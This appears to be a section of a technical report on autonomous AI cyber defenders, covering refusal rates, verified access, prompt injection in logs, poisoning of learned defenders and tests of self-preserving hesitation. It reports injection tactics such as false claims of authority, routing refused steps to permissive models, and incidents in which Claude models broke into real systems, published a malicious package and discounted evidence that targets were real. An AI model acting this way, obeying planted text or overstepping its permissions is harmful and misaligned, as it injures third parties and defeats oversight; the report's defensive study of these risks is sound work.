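Military defenders may face a similar problem. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of questions about military law and rules, the model that refused most often did so only 1.7% of the time. But refusals tended to concentrate in high-consequence situations, such as questions about when rules of engagement permit force. A patrol boat crew that consults such a model could lose its advice when deciding whether to use force.

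### Why a refusal costs more in an autonomous agent

An analyst who meets a refusal can explain the task again or do it by hand, but an agent working alone at night may have nobody to do either. Suppose the agent has to analyse malware and then harden the infected machine. If it met refusals independently at each step, at the 2024 rates, it would complete both only 0.657 × 0.562 ≈ 37% of the time.

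Campbell and colleagues warn that after a refusal, the agent may report the task as complete while the system is still exposed. This is a prediction, since they did not test agents, but Saebo and colleagues' results show that refusals can come late. Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) on average before a filter stopped it. An agent stopped at that point may have taken a server offline but not yet cleaned it. The harness, the software around the model, should therefore record a refusal as a failed step, keep the alert open and notify someone.

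Owners should also measure refusals before they rely on an agent. The test should use real logs and malware from past incidents, because a filter that blocks an attack's actual commands may let a summary of the attack through. It should count completed tasks instead of searching for apologetic phrases. It should also include some requests that the agent ought to refuse, because otherwise a model that never refuses would get the best score.

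### Judging a request by its content

One remedy is to decide from what a request would accomplish instead of from its topic or stated purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
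- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer would improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

In effect, these ratings estimate $A$ and $D$ for each request, and the last one gives a weak clue about $p$.

Linder and colleagues show why stated purpose is a poor guide to which requests a model should refuse. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names such as "password", download them and delete the last day's audit logs. The models refused only when the request began by stating a malicious purpose. Defenders rarely need to delete audit logs, so a model that judged requests by the actions they involve could refuse both versions.

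The ratings don't determine how strict the rule should be. One example policy allows only requests with low potential for harm and at least a moderate defensive benefit. It would block a review of an organisation's internet address settings, although the experts judged that such a review contributes almost nothing to an attack. Two looser policies would allow it. Only the loosest would allow a request to silence night-time alerts about traffic to certain addresses. Silencing them might remove false alarms or hide a theft.

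Anthropic already uses a simpler scheme of this type. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it classifies cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use or benign, and responds differently to each category.

The main misuse risk is that an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs controls that track requests over time. The framework also needs software to assign the ratings. Experts have so far assigned them by hand and have sometimes disagreed. Even perfect ratings can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who makes the same request.

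An agent can sometimes find better evidence in its surroundings, such as signs that its target is a live system someone depends on. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues for taking the environment into account. But in its test of whether eight models noticed that they were in a production environment, six refused no more than 5% of the time. Content rules therefore have to catch dangerous work as well as permit more defensive work.

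### Verified access for defenders

A provider can also lower $p$ by checking who is asking. Suppose 2% of the unverified people who request a certain demonstration are attackers. With the 1% threshold from earlier, the provider should refuse them all. If verification cuts the share to 0.2%, the provider should help those who are verified.

| Access | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
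| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Malware analysis, checking flaws and patches | Verified defenders |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on live test targets | Selected defenders, with stronger checks |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
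| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration of a published flaw and offered safer help, while the version for verified defenders wrote it. That version declined to run the demonstration against a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI still blocks requests from verified defenders to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

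The best evidence that verification reduces refusals comes from Kassianik and colleagues. Before OpenAI verified their account, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking puzzles and refused most of the rest. After verification, it solved 87.2%. Its score on the defensive investigation fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, although it had not refused any of that work before verification. The runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed other things, so verification alone may not explain either change.

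An owner needs to arrange access before an attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though Red Team applications currently take longer. On many products, an administrator must then turn on the access. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access no longer permits long-lived API keys, the fixed passwords that many unattended programs use. An agent that still relies on one could lose access during an incident. Anthropic also warns that some permitted work will still be refused.

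Some defenders may not qualify for access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. A contractor building a naval defender therefore can't assume it will qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. OpenAI has since brought its cyber models to more organisations through the security products they already use, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

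Verified access can be misused because verification confirms who owns an account, but not who controls the agent using it. An attacker who steals the account or hijacks the agent gets a more permissive model, and so does a dishonest employee. The programmes therefore require strong login checks. Anthropic also keeps records of use by default, which helps it detect misuse but sends data from a breach outside the owner's network. The owner can reduce the risk by giving each agent the lowest level of access that covers its work. For example, an agent that analyses malware doesn't need permission to attack live systems.

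### Handing a refused step to a person or another tool

The owner can also reduce $D$, the harm a refusal causes, by arranging for someone or something else to finish the work. Hugging Face ran its blocked analysis on its own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The company finished in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

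The second tool has to be suited to the step that the first one refused. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which refused 93% of low-risk demonstrations in Saebo and colleagues' test. Opus 4.8 may help with a programming question that the filters blocked by mistake, but it is a poor backup for checking a patch.

Automatic handovers create a misuse risk because some refusals are correct. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a log file telling the agent to copy the company's passwords to an outside address, and the first model refuses. If the harness passes every refused step to a model that almost never refuses, the second model may carry out the attack.

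The owner should decide in advance which refused steps the agent may pass to a second tool without asking. Reading logs or taking malware apart is a reasonable choice if that tool runs on an isolated machine with no internet access or credentials. Before any step that runs an exploit or changes a live system, a person should see the original request, the reason for the refusal and where the instruction came from, then decide whether to approve it. People under pressure may approve too readily, and at night they may not answer. If nobody answers, the agent should use a fallback that the owner has already authorised, such as disconnecting an infected machine that nobody depends on, and report that the rest of the work is unfinished.

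## Protecting the defender from takeover while it works

An AI defender is exposed to takeover because it has to read material that attackers can write, and its privileges make it worth capturing. A website's server usually records part of a hostile request word for word, so an attacker can put text in front of the defender without an account or stolen password. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to disguise it.

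### False readings and poisoned training

A trained policy responds to readings, such as which machines appear compromised, rather than to written instructions. An attacker who falsifies those readings while the agent is still learning can teach it a bad policy, which is called poisoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) studied two ways to do this: reversing the sign of a small share of the rewards, such as 5%, and reporting one clean machine as compromised and one compromised machine as clean.

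Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, took the second method further on an emulated network of 100 machines. The defender could isolate a machine, reconnect it, move the critical server elsewhere or do nothing. The attacker knew only part of the network, so it trained its own agent on that part and used it to estimate which false readings would do the most damage. If $s'$ is the true next state and $a'$ is the best action there, the attacker looked for false readings $\delta$ that made that action seem as poor as possible:

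$$\min_{\delta}\; Q(s'+\delta,\,a')$$

The strongest attack falsified at most four readings per step, all from a list of ten machines. Under this attack, the defender lost the critical server in almost every experiment. Without falsified readings, the best policy protected the server and preserved 82 machines.

The countermeasure reverses the attacker's calculation. For each training example, it finds the few readings that, if flipped, would most improve the action that currently looks best, then trains on the corrected example. The average share of experiments in which the defender lost the server fell below 30%, even when the defender misjudged how many readings were false. The method did little harm when there was no attack, but it slowed training considerably because it had to check every machine. The correction is also partly a guess, since the defender knows only which action looks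 best after the tampering.

Keeping the model secret offered little protection. False readings that the attacker developed by practising on an agent trained with one algorithm also worked against an agent trained with another.

An owner can avoid this kind of poisoning by training the agent in a closed simulator and then freezing its policy. But a frozen policy can't adapt to new attacks, and an attacker may still be able to mislead it. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) warned that attackers could bias what a defender observes just by acting on machines they already control.

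*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) demonstrated a similar attack on a frozen defender in the CAGE 2 simulator. The defender prevented disruption of the operational server in at least 99.7% of episodes against the scripted attackers B-line and Meander, but in 59.4% against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. That rate fell to 49.4% when episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100. The trained attacker had learned to attack users' machines that it no longer needed. While the defender restored those machines, the attacker kept its hold on a more valuable server.

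Meijer tested only one defender, which was not among the competition's leading entries. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a different simulator, where every defender's return dropped significantly against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In the same simulator, a rule-based defender lost about 6,100 points on average without false alarms and 61,700 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Doing nothing lost about 81,000, so an attacker who can provoke a few false alarms might remove most of the benefit of such a defender.

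Engineers can train the defender against these learned attackers, but Meijer cites earlier research in which a retrained attacker found a new weakness. The owner should therefore test the final version against an attacker trained to beat that version.

### Planted text in logs and alerts

Language-model agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. The model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as one stream of text, and can confuse the two.

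Four experiments tested this on agents that read logs or alerts:

- Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to label synthetic security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious entries with planted text.
- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models cloud logs to read and tools for running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.
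- Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose faults in three test applications. The attacker sent only requests that any outsider could send, which left false explanations in the logs.
- Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Gemini models on alerts from a simulated company. The attacker learned after each attempt whether the model had dismissed the attack, and could then try a different story.

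| Experiment | What counted as success for the attacker | No added defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | The model hid or played down the attack | 26.6% on average | 11.8% with fixed answer options |
| Shah | The model issued the exact planted command | 0–86%, depending on the model | 0–30% when told only to report |
| Pasquini and colleagues | The agent chose the attacker's harmful "repair" | 90% of 180 trials | 0% with outsiders' text removed |
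| Canale, Gemini 4 | The model dismissed the attack within four attempts | 17% | 8% with limits on what it could dismiss |

Crude commands mostly failed. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore its instructions never made it label a malicious entry harmless. None of the ten standard injections that Pasquini and colleagues tried worked. In Canale's test, fixed instructions changed one verdict by a smaller Gemini model and none by Gemini 4. The attacks that succeeded used false claims of authority, invented diagnoses or plausible excuses for suspicious activity. With no defence in place, a false claim of authority made GPT-4o mini label 68% of malicious entries harmless. An owner who tests an agent only with crude commands will overestimate its safety.

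A model can also recognise planted text and still issue a dangerous command. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the text in 80% of Shah's trials but issued a dangerous command in 16%, sometimes one it had devised itself. Llama 3.3 70B, the most easily misled model, also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so part of its problem was that it readily acted on whatever it read.

A defender can also miss attacks through ordinary mistakes. Before Canale's attacker added any text, the smaller Gemini model dismissed 19 of 46 attacks and Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28. The 17% in the table is four of the 24 attacks that Gemini 4 had not dismissed at that stage.

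Summarising was the task most vulnerable to attack in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. With no defence, text that imitated the structure of a log distorted 96% of summaries. The summaries omitted the attack or played it down, but rarely described it as harmless outright. The NCSC's Dave Chismon recommends summarising threat intelligence as one of several low-risk jobs for AI agents, but summarising raw logs is riskier because a distorted summary can lead an analyst to ignore a real attack. The analyst should therefore also see the original alerts.

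### What filtering takes away

The simplest filters look for suspicious text. In Shah's test, each of the three filters that inspected the logs caught at most one of the 32 planted texts, although they detected the same texts outside a log.

Pasquini and colleagues instead removed from the logs any text that an outsider could have written. Before deployment, their software sends marked requests to every part of an application and records where the marks appear in the logs. After deployment, it replaces the values in those places with neutral labels such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused ten errors. This stopped every attack they repeated, without making the agents worse at handling ordinary faults. It would not stop malicious text in a field that the setup had missed, or an attack through another channel, such as a compromised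 tool.

They expect their attack to work against security agents too, but their defence may not carry over as easily. Outsiders' text rarely helps an agent diagnose a fault, but an agent investigating an intrusion may need the exact file name or command the attacker used. Without it, the agent could mistake an attempted break-in for a typing error. Conventional software could check the text for known attacks before removing it, but would miss attacks nobody had anticipated.

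Telling the defender to report its findings without fixing anything can also reduce the danger. When Shah gave the models this instruction, seven of the eight issued the planted command in under 2% of trials. But somebody else then has to make the repair, which takes time.

### Privileges, approval and speed

Cutting an agent's privileges reduces what an attacker gains by capturing it, and requiring approval lets a person stop a harmful action. Both measures can also weaken the defence. For example, an agent without permission to isolate a server can't help when one needs isolating, even if it is retrained.

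Suppose, for illustration, that a company faces 100 intrusions a year and loses 10 points for each one the agent doesn't stop.

| Arrangement | Intrusions stopped | Response time | Damage if captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full privileges | 90 | 10 seconds | 1,000 points |
| Limited privileges (users' machines only) | 70 | 10 seconds | 100 points |
| Human approval for every action | 45 | 20 minutes | 300 points |
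| Limited privileges, with approval for anything further | 80 | 10 seconds or 20 minutes | 370 points |

Requiring approval halves the number of intrusions stopped, because half of the attackers who would otherwise be stopped finish within 20 minutes. The example also assumes that the approver lets through 30% of the damage from a captured agent. The last arrangement stops 70 intrusions automatically and half of the 20 that need approval, for a total of 80. A captured agent can do 100 points of damage without approval and 30% of the other 900 with it, for a total of 370.

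If $c$ is the chance that an attacker captures the agent during the year, the expected losses are:

- $100 + 1000c$ with full privileges
- $300 + 100c$ with limited privileges
- $550 + 300c$ with approval for every action
- $200 + 370c$ with the combination

Full privileges are best if $c$ is below about 16%, the combination is best between 16% and 37%, and limited privileges are best above that. Attackers can raise $c$ to 16% by trying repeatedly, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, about 173 attempts are enough.

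Requiring human approval for every action is never the best choice with these numbers, although this resembles Chismon's recommendation that a human weigh each action. It would work better if people responded faster or if the agent often caused damage by mistake. The example leaves out such mistakes, which are Chismon's main concern.

The approver may also be easier to fool than the example assumes. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added accurate details, such as the exact version of the server software, to the attacker's false diagnosis. This made the harmful repair look better researched. An approver therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent's explanation.

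### The NATO group's design for a contested system

Kott and colleagues require an agent on a military vehicle to be stealthy. Stealth helps protect the agent from malware but also makes it harder to supervise, because the enemy may detect its reports. Their reference architecture still requires that, on request, the agent send its controller the data needed to judge whether it is trustworthy. The controller can also redirect or modify the agent when communications allow.

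The agent may delete or quarantine software without asking, but only on its own computer and within its rules of engagement. It has to weigh the risks first, because it could disable something the vehicle needs. Kott and colleagues accept some of this risk because enemy malware could cause death or destruction if the agent did nothing.

Confining the agent to one computer limits what an attacker can destroy directly by capturing it. But the agents warn and teach one another, so a captured agent could mislead the rest, for example with false warnings that make them isolate healthy systems. The architecture's security appendix warns that a compromised agent could spread false lessons and an enemy could introduce fake agents. It recommends that agents verify one another's identity with protected cryptographic keys and watch one another's behaviour.

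The appendix also calls for a security chip that checks the agent's software when the computer starts. Such a chip can't detect attacks on software that is already running, as the appendix notes. The check would also miss prompt injection, which changes what a language model reads but leaves its program intact.

### Limiting the damage from a takeover

An owner can first separate reading from acting. One model reads the logs and fills in a short form with details such as the machine's name and the suspected problem. Another component, which never sees the raw text, decides what to do. Text planted in the logs then can't trigger an arbitrary command, but it can still make the first model report that an attack is harmless or that a healthy server is infected. Pandey and Bhujang measured their 11.8% on a model that could only choose among fixed answers.

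The component that acts should have narrow permissions that expire, such as permission to isolate one machine within the next ten minutes. Shah also recommends minimal privileges, automatic checks on commands and approval for changes, but did not test them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, limited permissions and isolation. Every run in its evaluation ended in a verified deployment or a logged failure. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the system would resist a determined attacker. Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse within their limits, and they may expire during a long attack.

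The same principle applies to dismissing alerts. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent 102 of 127 detected attacks to analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided. The model could dismiss the remaining alerts only if it reported high confidence. It cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the other 25 attacks, but in three further simulations it hid four attacks. The rules also can't help with attacks the system doesn't detect, and it detected only 17% of attacks of types its designers hadn't used to tune it.

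Where possible, the agent's actions should be reversible. It can quarantine a file instead of deleting it, or isolate a machine for half an hour unless someone extends the isolation. This limits the harm from mistakes, but reversing an action can't recover stolen data or lost working time. An attacker could also provoke the same reversible action repeatedly to keep a service offline.

The owner should restore the agent from a clean copy on a schedule, without waiting for signs of a takeover. Kott and colleagues cite FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of a computer and neither can see who holds it without making a move. If the owner restores the agent every 24 hours and a takeover is equally likely at any moment, the attacker keeps control for 12 hours on average. Restoring every hour cuts that to 30 minutes but interrupts the defence more often. Restoring the agent achieves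 little if the fresh copy reads the same text the attacker planted, so the owner also has to quarantine the logs and saved notes that the captured agent used.

Finally, a second defender can catch what the first one misses if it doesn't share the same weakness. Using a different model may not be enough, since the false readings in the experiment by Han and colleagues worked on agents trained with two different algorithms. It is safer to give the second defender different evidence, such as network traffic measurements that contain no text from outsiders. In Canale's results, an attacker that rewrote its cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

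The owner then has to decide what happens when the two defenders disagree. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of capturing each one. If either can wipe a server alone, the attacker has a 9.75% chance of gaining that power. If both must agree, the chance falls to 0.25%, but the attacker has a 9.75% chance of being able to block a necessary wipe. A reasonable compromise is to let either defender raise an alarm or briefly isolate a machine, but require both to agree on anything that can't be undone.

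## Testing whether a defender holds back when it is at risk

Even after training a defender carefully and protecting it from takeover, an owner doesn't know whether it will act when acting endangers it. The owner can test this directly by giving it the same task with and without the danger and comparing the results. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports this comparison for eight language models in a simple game.

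### The treasure experiment

The game takes place on a grid of 30 by 30 squares and resembles Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for resources. At each step, the model receives a short description of the nearby squares and chooses whether to move or stay. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying uses 1, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. The researchers never told the models to survive.

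The researchers told each model to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and crossed a poison area in the other, where the instructions included a warning that an agent stepping on the poison "will die soon". They also measured hesitation by counting sideways moves and other actions near the poison that didn't take the agent north.

| Model | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poison | Hesitation, safe path | Hesitation, poison |
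|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Three models that always complied on the safe path complied only a third of the time when they had to cross poison. GPT-4o spent more than half of its 20 steps hesitating. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up just as often but barely hesitated, so an owner who watched only for hesitation would have missed the problem. GPT-4o-mini failed half the time even without poison, which suggests that its failures came mostly from a lack of skill.

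Every compliance figure is a multiple of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six runs. If the poison made no difference and 4 of a model's 12 runs failed at random, all four failures would fall in the poison condition about 3% of the time. Three models showed that pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall result. The perfect scores are less conclusive, because a model that complies only 60% of the time would still comply in all six runs in about 5% of tests.

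It is also unclear whether turning back was a mistake. The models that always complied moved about 7 squares north on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. They may have died before reaching the treasure, in which case "compliance" only means that they were willing to try. The instructions gave no value for the treasure or the agent. Under the break-even rule, an agent should turn back if crossing will kill it without securing the treasure.

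Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. That is plausible, but a model could also turn back because it reads the warning as a rule of the game. The prompt only describes death, and nothing happens to the model when its agent dies. Newer models have also overtaken all eight that were tested. The experiment is good evidence that a described danger can make a language model abandon a task, but it doesn't show how often a current model would stop defending a real server.

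### Threats of shutdown and forced answers

The instructions that accompany a threat can matter more than the threat. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 tasks that required them to decline unanswerable questions, ask for clarification or find errors in draft solutions. Some prompts opened with a threat to the model's survival, such as shutdown or replacement, and some ended with an instruction that ruled out the right response, for example by forbidding the model to refuse. Each model attempted every task three times per condition, giving 873 answers per model in each condition.

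| Added to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Threat alone | Changed by less than 3 points in all 11 models |
| Threat and forced answer | Fell by 12–30 points in 8 models |
| Harmless message and forced answer | Fell by 5–27 points in the same 8 models |

Kumar concludes that the forced answer causes the fall and the threat does not. This is right about threats on their own, but a threat can change how large a fall the instruction causes. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points when the instruction came with a harmless message and 30 when it came with a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, losing 27 points with the harmless message and 16 with the threat.

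Part of the fall also comes from the scoring, because a model ordered not to refuse unanswerable questions gets them wrong if it obeys. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 16%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed. This looks more like obedience to a bad instruction than "cognitive collapse", Kumar's term for it.

None of these tasks let a model protect itself by doing less, so the study doesn't measure whether models hold back. But it does show how a test prompt can cause the failure being tested for. An agent required to give a verdict on every server may declare one clean without enough evidence to know. The test should therefore use the same instructions as the deployed system and keep them identical in every condition.

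Studies of models resisting shutdown also have limits. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the property.

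That rating is based on two studies. One put 16 models into sudden crises in which a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing their goal, so the models may have been solving the immediate problem rather than protecting themselves. In the other, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. Uuk and colleagues could not rule out role-play in either study, and they reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025. Resisting shutdown to finish a task also differs from abandoning a task to survive, so a model that never does one may still do the other.

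### Three versions of the same attack

An owner can test more directly whether a defender holds back by running the same attack in three versions. For the patrol boat, a hostile craft approaches the moored ship each time, and only the danger of blocking it changes. For a network agent, an intruder has taken over a server, and evicting the intruder may set off malware that wipes a machine.

| Version | Patrol boat | Network agent |
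|---|---|---|
| No hazard | Blocking endangers nothing | The malware is inactive |
| Hazard to other equipment | Blocking may sink an empty barge worth as much as the boat | The malware may wipe a monitoring server |
| Hazard to the defender | Blocking may sink the boat | The malware may wipe the agent's own host |

The owner should choose an attack that the defender should clearly resist, such as the earlier one with a boat worth 20 points. Some runs with a boat worth 80, where staying clear would be correct, are a useful separate check, because otherwise a defender that always blocks would get a perfect score. The defender must receive the boat's current value in both cases, or it cannot tell them apart.

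Next, the owner checks that the defender can do the task when there is no hazard. If it stops the craft in only half of those runs, as GPT-4o-mini did on the safe path, engineers should improve its skills or tools before anyone tests whether it holds back when at risk. A success rate of 85% would be a reasonable minimum for a routine attack.

The prompts for the three versions should be the same length and differ only in which machine is at risk, since wording alone can trigger refusals. The equipment at risk should also have the same future value. If the boat could guard other ships tomorrow and the barge is due for scrap, staying clear may be a sensible way to preserve the boat for later work. Setting the test on the last night of the mission removes that difference.

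The hazard can also lower the score by itself. If blocking sinks the boat half the time before the boat can stop the craft, the boat will succeed less often even if it never holds back. The simulator should therefore decide whether the boat sinks only after recording whether it stopped the craft. For a network agent, the malware should wipe the host only after the agent has finished evicting the intruder or has given up.

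Finally, the score has to be independent of the defender's reward. It could be, for instance, a count of compromised machines from the simulator's records. The owner should also record harm to bystanders, because a boat could protect both itself and the ship by ramming a fishing vessel.

### A worked example

Suppose the owner runs each version 200 times, and the runs are independent. The boat stops the craft in 180 runs with no hazard and in 144 runs with a hazard to itself, for success rates of 90% and 72%. The drop and its 95% interval are

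$$0.90 - 0.72 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.075$$

The success rate drops by 18 points, with an interval from about 10.5 to 25.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With only six runs per version, the same success rates would have a margin of about 43 points either way, and the owner could conclude almost nothing.

The drop doesn't yet show that the boat is protecting itself. A hazard makes the scene more complicated, and the boat may be reluctant to damage anything valuable. The runs with a hazard to other equipment can separate these explanations:

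| Success with the barge at risk | Further drop with the boat at risk | 95% interval | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17 points | 9 to 25 | The boat holds back to protect itself |
| 81% | 9 points | 1 to 17 | Some of both |
| 73% | 1 point | −8 to 10 | Any hazard makes the boat cautious or confuses it |

In the last case, teaching the boat to value itself less would probably not help. The engineers should instead look at how it handles hazards in general, for example whether its training penalised every collision equally. The interval is still wide enough to include a modest amount of self-protection, so the owner might want more runs before ruling that out.

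The calculation fails if the runs aren't really independent. Repeating one scenario 200 times mostly measures how the defender handles that scenario. Kumar found that a model's repeated answers to the same task were strongly correlated, at between 0.55 and 0.96 depending on the model. Suppose the owner uses 20 scenarios, runs each 10 times and finds a correlation of 0.55. The number of independent runs that would give the same information is

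$$\frac{200}{1 + (10-1) \times 0.55} \approx 34$$

The interval for the 18-point drop would then run from about 0 to 36 points. A better design would have 200 different scenarios and use all of them in each version. Comparing the results scenario by scenario also improves precision, because an attack that is hard to stop in one version will usually be hard to stop in the other two.

### When models discounted signs that targets were real

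A test is useful only if the defender behaves in it as it would during a real attack. A policy trained on network readings doesn't reason about whether it is in a test, but it may act differently when real readings don't resemble simulated ones. Language models, however, often comment on being tested. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were unusual. Anthropic saw this as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

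Treating a real setting as a test can have serious consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the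 model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed key moments with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. In its first report, in July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements that they thought the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

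This makes it harder to correct a test for the defender's suspicion that it is being tested. The obvious method is to discard every run in which the defender says it is in a test, but if such statements are partly excuses for what it was going to do anyway, this removes some of the behaviour the owner most needs to see.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, evidence that the company was real did not change how often the model acted against it. A banner denying permission cut the rate from 69% of replays to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Tests of a defender should therefore also vary what it is allowed to do, particularly if it might chase an attacker onto someone else's machines.

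### How suspicion distorts a test in both directions

A defender that thinks a test is simulated may take risks it would avoid in reality. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did this in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. This time the model was right, so the figures may overstate how recklessly the models would act if they thought the situation was real. Similarly, a patrol boat controlled by a language model might readily sacrifice itself in a simulator, where nothing is lost, but hold back in a real harbour.

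Suspicion can also make a model more restrained. Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, two agents were about to run out of energy, and each could kill the other to take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the runs with or without that sentence. These samples were probably as small as in the treasure experiment, but they suggest that an owner can't assume all models will react to a simulation in the same way.

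A defender could take good behaviour in a test to mean either boldness or caution. If it expects the examiners to reward courage, it may pass the test but hold back during a real attack, whereas a defender that expects them to check for reckless actions may do too little in the test and defend properly afterwards. A single success rate can't distinguish these cases.

The owner can measure the effect by labelling half of the runs in each version as an exercise. Suppose the boat's success rate falls by 18 points without the label, from 90% to 72%, but by only 5 points with it, from 90% to 85%. The boat may then also hold back less whenever it guesses that an unlabelled run is an exercise, so its true drop could exceed 18 points. With 200 runs in each group, the 13-point difference between the two drops has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the owner needs at least 200 runs per group.

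Another approach is to put the defender in real danger where little would be lost. For example, an owner with a clean copy of a network agent can stage an intrusion on a working network and actually delete the agent if it triggers the trap. A drill with real boats would be much more expensive, but a few runs with an old boat could show whether the simulator's results hold for real boats. Anthropic's incidents are a reason to check before any such drill that the defender and the staged attacker can't reach anyone else's systems.

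Test runs should also last about as long as the real work. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits into replays of the Mythos 5 incident. The model stopped its harmful activity in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A short test that opens with the boat's value and then presents one attack could therefore overstate how reliably the boat would follow its instructions at the end of a long night. Some tests should give the instructions early and introduce the hazard hours later.

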